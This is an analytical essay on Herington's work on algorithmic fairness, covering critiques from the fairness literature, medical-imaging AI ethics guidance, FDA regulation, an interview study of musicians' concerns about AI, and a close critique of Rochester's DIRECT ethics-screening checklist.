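Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton presented a similar criticism, *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), at the same conference and on the same day as Herington. Their paper borrows a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and measure how far ours falls short of it. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual complaint and ask what causes the problem and who should correct it. Closing the gap with the ideal can make matters worse. For example, a just society might pay no attention to race, but ending affirmative action now would not necessarily bring that society closer.

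Fazelpour and Lipton think that most work on algorithmic fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose an ideal, express it as some kind of parity between groups, and adjust the algorithm until the numbers come closer together. Every remedy is then a change to the algorithm, even when the problem has another cause. Herington agrees that causes are important, but Fazelpour and Lipton put more weight on responsibility. A bad distribution alone does not show whether the bank, the legislature or somebody else ought to repair it.

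They also describe a judge who denies parole to every defendant, regardless of the facts of the case. The judge treats all groups alike but wrongs many of the defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes a related distinction between accounts on which fairness depends on comparing people and those on which it does not. The judge's decisions can count as unfair under distributive fairness if it gives priority to the worst off, because a judge who read the files could release some prisoners and leave nobody worse off. But that is the wrong reason to call them unfair, because a prisoner with a good case for parole has a complaint about due process, however release would affect the distribution of well-being.

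Herington and Lipton had a chance to discuss these problems soon afterwards at an online workshop at Rochester. PhilEvents' *Algorithmic Ethics* (2020) gives the date as 1 May and lists Herington as the contact and Lipton among the speakers. Each session paired a philosopher with a computer scientist, and the topics included how to measure bias in unjust or non-ideal contexts.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that fairness metrics miss structural injustice because they usually draw on ideals of distributive justice. Structural injustice, a concept associated with the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, exists when institutions and ordinary social practices put some groups at a lasting disadvantage, often without anyone intending it. This argument is a serious challenge to Herington, who diagnoses the problem much as Kasirzadeh does but proposes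 a distributive remedy. He can answer part of it, since he includes people's status and power as citizens among the things to equalise. But an agency could use an algorithm to send help to the same poor district every year, and score well on most distributive measures, while the housing rules that keep the district poor stayed in place.

In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025), Tang, London, Kasirzadeh and colleagues propose including some of this background in the measurements. They define social determinants as contextual variables that shape people's attributes and outcomes without pertaining to specific individuals. The quality of a neighbourhood's schools would be an example. Their proposal would help most with the ongoing oppression that Herington says existing models leave out, though researchers would still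 have to decide which features of a society count as unjust.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi complain in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) that researchers often propose fairness criteria with only a loose link to moral philosophy. Theories of distributive justice generally concern what individuals should have, whereas most fairness criteria compare groups. Hertweck and colleagues call their way of connecting the two "approximate justice". Herington's principle needs a connection of this kind, because "the least well-off" could mean the poorest people or the poorest group. If all 40 visits from the social worker went to the richest members of the disadvantaged group, the group's average would rise while its poorest members got nothing.

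### Can an algorithm be fair at all?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has recently raised a more radical objection, that algorithmic fairness may be a category error. A category error means attributing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as weight to Tuesday. If Narayanan is right, it makes no sense to ask whether a classifier is fair, and we can ask this only of something else, such as the institution that uses it.

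Herington's proposal avoids much of this. Distributive fairness concerns the results of using an algorithm, so the same classifier can do well by this measure in a welfare office and badly in a bank. But the distribution also depends on everything else the society does. If the government gave a grant to everyone the bank refused, the distribution would improve without any change to the classifier, and it would be odd to say the algorithm had become fairer.

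The best response is probably to compare how people fare with and without the algorithm, holding other policies fixed. According to *Herington2020MeasuringFairness*, a student's notes on the paper, Herington recommends examining the effects on different groups before and after an algorithm comes into use. The comparison is then a way to judge the decision to adopt the algorithm, for which a bank or ministry can be held responsible. On this reading, the category error is mostly one of wording. The measurement problem remains, though, because other things may change at the same time. Effects in one institution can also depend on another. An abstract listed by AIES describes a simple simulation of predictive policing and trials, in which looking at only one part of the system could make blatantly unfair practices seem fair.

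PhilPapers lists one work that cites the paper, Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach's "Proceed with Caution" (2021). Herington returned to the theme in 2025 with what PhilPeople lists as a "justice-first" approach to AI systems that continuously monitor health care.

The student's notes raise a practical problem with using algorithms to repair injustice. An organisation has to record who belongs to a disadvantaged group to know whether it is helping that group, but European data protection law requires it to collect as little personal information as possible. Auditors of REM!X, a well-being app from the telecoms company Telefónica, had this problem, according to an abstract in EasyChair's programme. The app did not collect users' gender, age, race or religion, in order to protect their privacy. The auditors had to rely on five focus groups with the developers and on comments in the Google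 Play Store, and could identify only hypothetical risks of discrimination.

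## AI in practice: medical guidance, interviews with musicians and ethics consultation

In *Doctors, patients, algorithms, and avatars* (2024), a University of Rochester magazine article, Herington explains algorithmic bias with a case from health insurance. An insurer wanted to find the patients who would need the most care and enrol them in prevention programmes. Its algorithm measured need by how much each patient's care had cost the year before. Black patients had less access to care, so they had used less of it than equally sick white patients, and the algorithm rated them as lower risk.

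The insurer needed to know who was ill, but it chose to predict cost instead. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would pass both conditional fairness tests and still send help to the wrong people. Choosing training data more carefully, which the article suggests as one remedy for bias, would not help much here unless the insurer also changed what it was trying to predict.

According to the article, Herington began writing about AI in 2017, after reading press reports about algorithms that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. In July 2025 he gave a talk called "AI, Bias, and the Ethics of Patient Care" to the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, in a session on balancing innovation and responsibility. Medical physicists check, among other things, that scanners and radiotherapy machines deliver the right dose.

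### Guidance for medical imaging

From 2021 to 2023, Herington served on the AI task force of the Society of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging (SNMMI). Nuclear medicine uses small amounts of radioactive material to diagnose and treat disease. In a PET scan, for instance, a patient receives a radioactive tracer and the scanner records where the tracer collects in the body. AI can produce a clear image from a shorter scan or a lower dose, or outline a tumour that a doctor would otherwise trace by hand. Mistakes in either task may be hard to see in the final image.

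The society set up the task force in the summer of 2020. According to *Issues and Challenges in Applications of Artificial Intelligence to Nuclear Medicine* (Rahmim, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2022), the task force had nearly 20 members, including physicists, physicians, engineers, statisticians and representatives of industry and regulators. In its first work on ethics, which the paper also summarises, the task force held that the profession has a duty to test whether a system performs worse for some groups of patients. It favoured prospective testing, in which researchers try a system on new patients instead of old records.

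Two papers followed in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine* in 2023, with the same main title and the same twelve authors, Herington listed first. Melissa McCradden is a bioethicist at a children's hospital in Toronto, Kathleen Creel is a philosopher, and most of the others work in imaging. The authors disclose that Sven Zuehlsdorff is a full-time employee of Siemens Medical Solutions, which sells scanners. An industry employee knows how companies build these devices, but also has an interest in how much the guidance requires of those companies.

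The October paper, *Ethical Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2023), covers deployment and governance. In December, Herington, McCradden and colleagues (2023) covered the earlier stages, when developers collect data, build a model and evaluate it. Each paper identifies four areas of ethical risk. Both include fairness towards marginalised populations and transparency about clinical performance. The October paper adds the autonomy of patients and clinicians, and the accountability of physicians and developers. The December paper adds the privacy of the people whose data developers use, and the quality of the data and the model.

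According to the University of Rochester's summary, the papers call for more openness about how accurate AI devices are and where they fail. They also outline ways to give everyone access to devices that work for them, whatever their race, ethnicity, gender or wealth. A patient may be worse off than before if her hospital buys a device that performs badly on people like her.

The authors based these recommendations on the traditional principles of medical and research ethics, with an emphasis on health justice, and called them preliminary. SNMMI's *AI Task Force* describes small working groups that meet monthly and present their work to the other members for comment. Such discussion is a reasonable way to decide which questions a developer ought to answer, especially when the group includes people who would have to act on the advice. It cannot show that patients do better when developers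 follow the recommendations, which would require comparing devices or hospitals that met them with others that did not. The deployment paper by Herington and colleagues has 35 citations in Scopus, a database of research publications, which shows that other scholars have noticed it but not whether any manufacturer has changed a device.

### Human oversight and regulation

Herington told the University of Rochester's magazine that keeping "a human in the loop" is more important than ever because AI tools can get things wrong. He means that a person should check a tool's output before anyone relies on it.

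Keeping a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Rahmim and colleagues warn that inaccurate advice from an AI system might make a physician's diagnoses worse, and that an explanation of the advice can persuade the physician to follow it even when it is wrong. A radiologist who would have spotted a tumour unaided might miss it because the software had marked the scan as clear. Testing the software alone will not reveal this problem, so researchers have to test how well doctors perform when they use it.

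Herington also wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to treat AI tools as medical devices. In 2024, he said the situation was "like the Wild West" because hospitals could adopt models that nobody had shown to work.

How much this would change depends on what the FDA requires. According to Rahmim and colleagues, most diagnostic AI in nuclear medicine should fall into the FDA's class of moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer of such a device usually files a notification comparing it with one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different concerns about safety or effectiveness. A company can often meet this standard without a trial showing that patients live longer or avoid needless surgery. FDA review would still be clearly better than no review, but it would not guarantee the prospective testing that the task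 force favoured.

In the same interview Herington said that impressive output from generative AI is no sign that a system can plan, or that it has beliefs or real emotions. The remark about planning is now out of date, since AI agents complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Success at long tasks does not settle whether they have beliefs or emotions. The sources consulted contain no statement by Herington on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

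### Interviews with musicians

Herington's main work on AI outside medicine is *Musicians’ ethical concerns about AI*, which he published in 2025 with Raffaella Borasi, an education researcher at Rochester, and six others. They interviewed 43 musicians in depth about generative AI that can produce music. The musicians worked in many genres and professional roles, and their experience with music technology varied widely.

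The team's approach drew on reflexive thematic analysis, a method developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. Researchers read the transcripts closely, label passages with short descriptions called codes, group the codes into themes, and check the themes against the transcripts. If a songwriter says that she no longer hires a drummer for her demos because software plays the part, one researcher might code this as "saves money" and another as "lost work for drummers". Both codes are reasonable, and researchers using this method need not treat either as wrong. Their backgrounds can affect what they notice. A political philosopher may well see a question about fairness in a passage that a record producer would take to be about craft. The method is called reflexive because it requires researchers to reflect on this influence.

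The researchers organised their findings around three tensions. The first is that musicians feared professionals would have fewer job opportunities, but also appreciated that AI could make individual musicians more independent and productive. These effects are hard to separate, because the imagined songwriter's independence means less work for the drummer.

Musicians feared that their work would be exploited, though they also saw benefits in the open exchange of music. A rule against learning from any recording without permission would protect them from AI companies, but it would also prohibit a teenager from copying a guitar solo. Anyone drafting such a rule would need to explain why a company training an AI model is different.

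Musicians worried that AI would worsen existing inequities in access, but recognised that it could let more people produce music. The authors conclude that developers need to consider justice and fairness, and that using AI to assist musicians raises different ethical questions from using it to replace them. This fits Herington's idea of distributive fairness, because the same drum software can benefit one musician and burden another.

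The interviews are good evidence that musicians have these reasons, but not of how common each reason is. A varied group helps researchers hear a wide range of views, but its proportions may not match those of the profession. People who agree to a long conversation about AI may also feel more strongly about it than most. Even if the 43 musicians were a random sample and half of them feared for their jobs, the share among all musicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

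On the other hand, a survey can easily miss distinctions that people make when they have time to explain themselves. Guerrero, Borasi and colleagues (2026), the same team without Herington, found that musicians who rejected AI for musical creativity often accepted it for tasks that other creative professionals usually do. A singer might refuse to let AI write a chorus but use it to design the album cover, and a yes-or-no question about whether she approved of AI in the arts would not let her describe that view.

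### DIRECT and its checklist

At Rochester, Herington developed the Digital Innovation and Research Ethics Consultation Service (DIRECT). He runs it with Kevin Boyd, associate director of the medical centre's chaplaincy services. Rochester's Clinical & Translational Science Institute supports the work. Translational research turns findings from basic science into treatments and public health measures. Herington and colleagues had earlier won a grant from the National Institutes of Health to create teaching modules that help new translational researchers deal with the ethical questions in their projects.

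The University of Rochester's *Digital Innovation and Research Ethics Consultation Service* describes two streams of advice. Digital innovation ethics covers health technologies, especially those that use AI, from design until after people have started using them. Research ethics covers the protection of human subjects and study design.

Every American university that does much medical research has an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve most studies on people before they begin. DIRECT advises teams earlier and more flexibly than the IRB does, while they can still change their plans easily. It does not replace the IRB or duplicate its work.

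An abstract by Herington, Kevin Li and Anthony Pisani, published by the University of Rochester, suggests another reason for such a service. Researchers can often reuse digital psychological data, such as messages sent to a mental health app, without IRB review if identifying details have been removed. Herington and his co-authors argue that removing these details leaves many social risks of research in place. If a study of anonymous messages linked a neighbourhood with drug abuse, employers could turn away applicants who live there, including people who never used the app.

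Exempting individuals from research of this kind is often impractical, so the authors put more weight on justice. Among other things, they ask researchers to share the benefits and burdens fairly, be open about how they use the data, explore ways for people to withdraw it, and give those affected a say in the study's design. DIRECT can raise these issues even when an IRB has nothing to review.

Teams can also screen their own work with the University of Rochester's *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist*, which adapts a World Health Organization framework. The April 2026 version has five parts and 27 questions, each answered "Yes", "No" or "Unclear". A team that answers "No" or "Unclear" more than twice in any part should pause and contact DIRECT. Ten questions are starred as critical safeguards, and a single "No" to any of them should lead to an immediate pause and an ethics consultation.

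A hypothetical tool predicts which hospital patients will become dangerously ill in the next twelve hours, using only heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results. A nurse sees the score and decides whether to call a doctor.

A useful starred question in the first part of the checklist is whether patients can opt out of AI-driven decisions or of the use of their data. A team building a tool for nurses might easily have overlooked this, and an answer of "No" is a good reason to stop and think.

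The second part works less well. Three of its six questions cover whether the team has plans to assess safety, efficacy and unintended uses. The other three cover whether the tool gives patients medical advice or therapy, whether it predicts stigmatised conditions, and whether it targets people by vulnerable or marginalised status. Under the rule, a team that answers "Yes" to the first three and "No" to the others should pause because of the "No" answers, even though they mean its tool is less risky. A chatbot that counselled uninsured teenagers about addiction could get "Yes" to all six and pass this part.

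The fourth part contains a starred question about whether the AI uses demographic features, such as race, sex or socioeconomic status, to make predictions. The imagined tool does not, so the team answers "No" and must pause immediately. If the team added race and income to the model, it could answer "Yes" and would no longer have to pause because of this question. The checklist does not indicate whether this is intended. The most likely explanation is that somebody mistakenly added warning signs to a form where "Yes" is normally the reassuring answer.

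Reversing the answer would not be quite right either, because it would stop the tools that use demographic features. Herington has argued that it can be legitimate to let a sensitive attribute affect a decision in order to repair an injustice. Leaving such attributes out also does not guarantee fairness; the insurer's algorithm, for example, disadvantaged Black patients through its use of cost. It would be better to ask whether the team can justify including or excluding these attributes.

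One of the questions without a star is whether the team has evaluated the tool in relevant sub-populations, which is closer to the insurer's problem. Even that evaluation would not have revealed the problem if the insurer had compared the scores with cost instead of illness. As with the Telefónica app, checking for bias may also require personal data that the tool itself does not need, and another question is whether the team collects only the data its project requires.

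A team can also easily avoid the immediate pause attached to starred questions by answering "Unclear". For example, a team that doesn't know who is accountable for the tool's outputs can give that answer without triggering the pause, as long as it has no more than one other "No" or "Unclear" in that part.

These faults matter less than they would in a binding rule, because the checklist is optional and Rochester presents it as a way to start a conversation, not as a full ethics review. An unnecessary pause for the hospital tool might mean one meeting for its team, where somebody at DIRECT would probably notice the reversed questions. The chatbot is more worrying because a team that passes the checklist isn't prompted to contact DIRECT.

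Rochester does not appear to have published figures on how many teams have used DIRECT or whether its advice has changed their projects. Herington has tested other ethical rules against data. In a 2023 talk on ventilator allocation, he warned that policies for sharing scarce resources often rely on untested assumptions about trade-offs between values. He and his collaborators used records of every intensive-care patient at a large medical centre in 2020 and 2021 to simulate three allocation protocols at different levels of scarcity. DIRECT could test the checklist much more simply, by applying it to finished projects, including some that had caused harm, and counting how many of the harmful ones it would have stopped.
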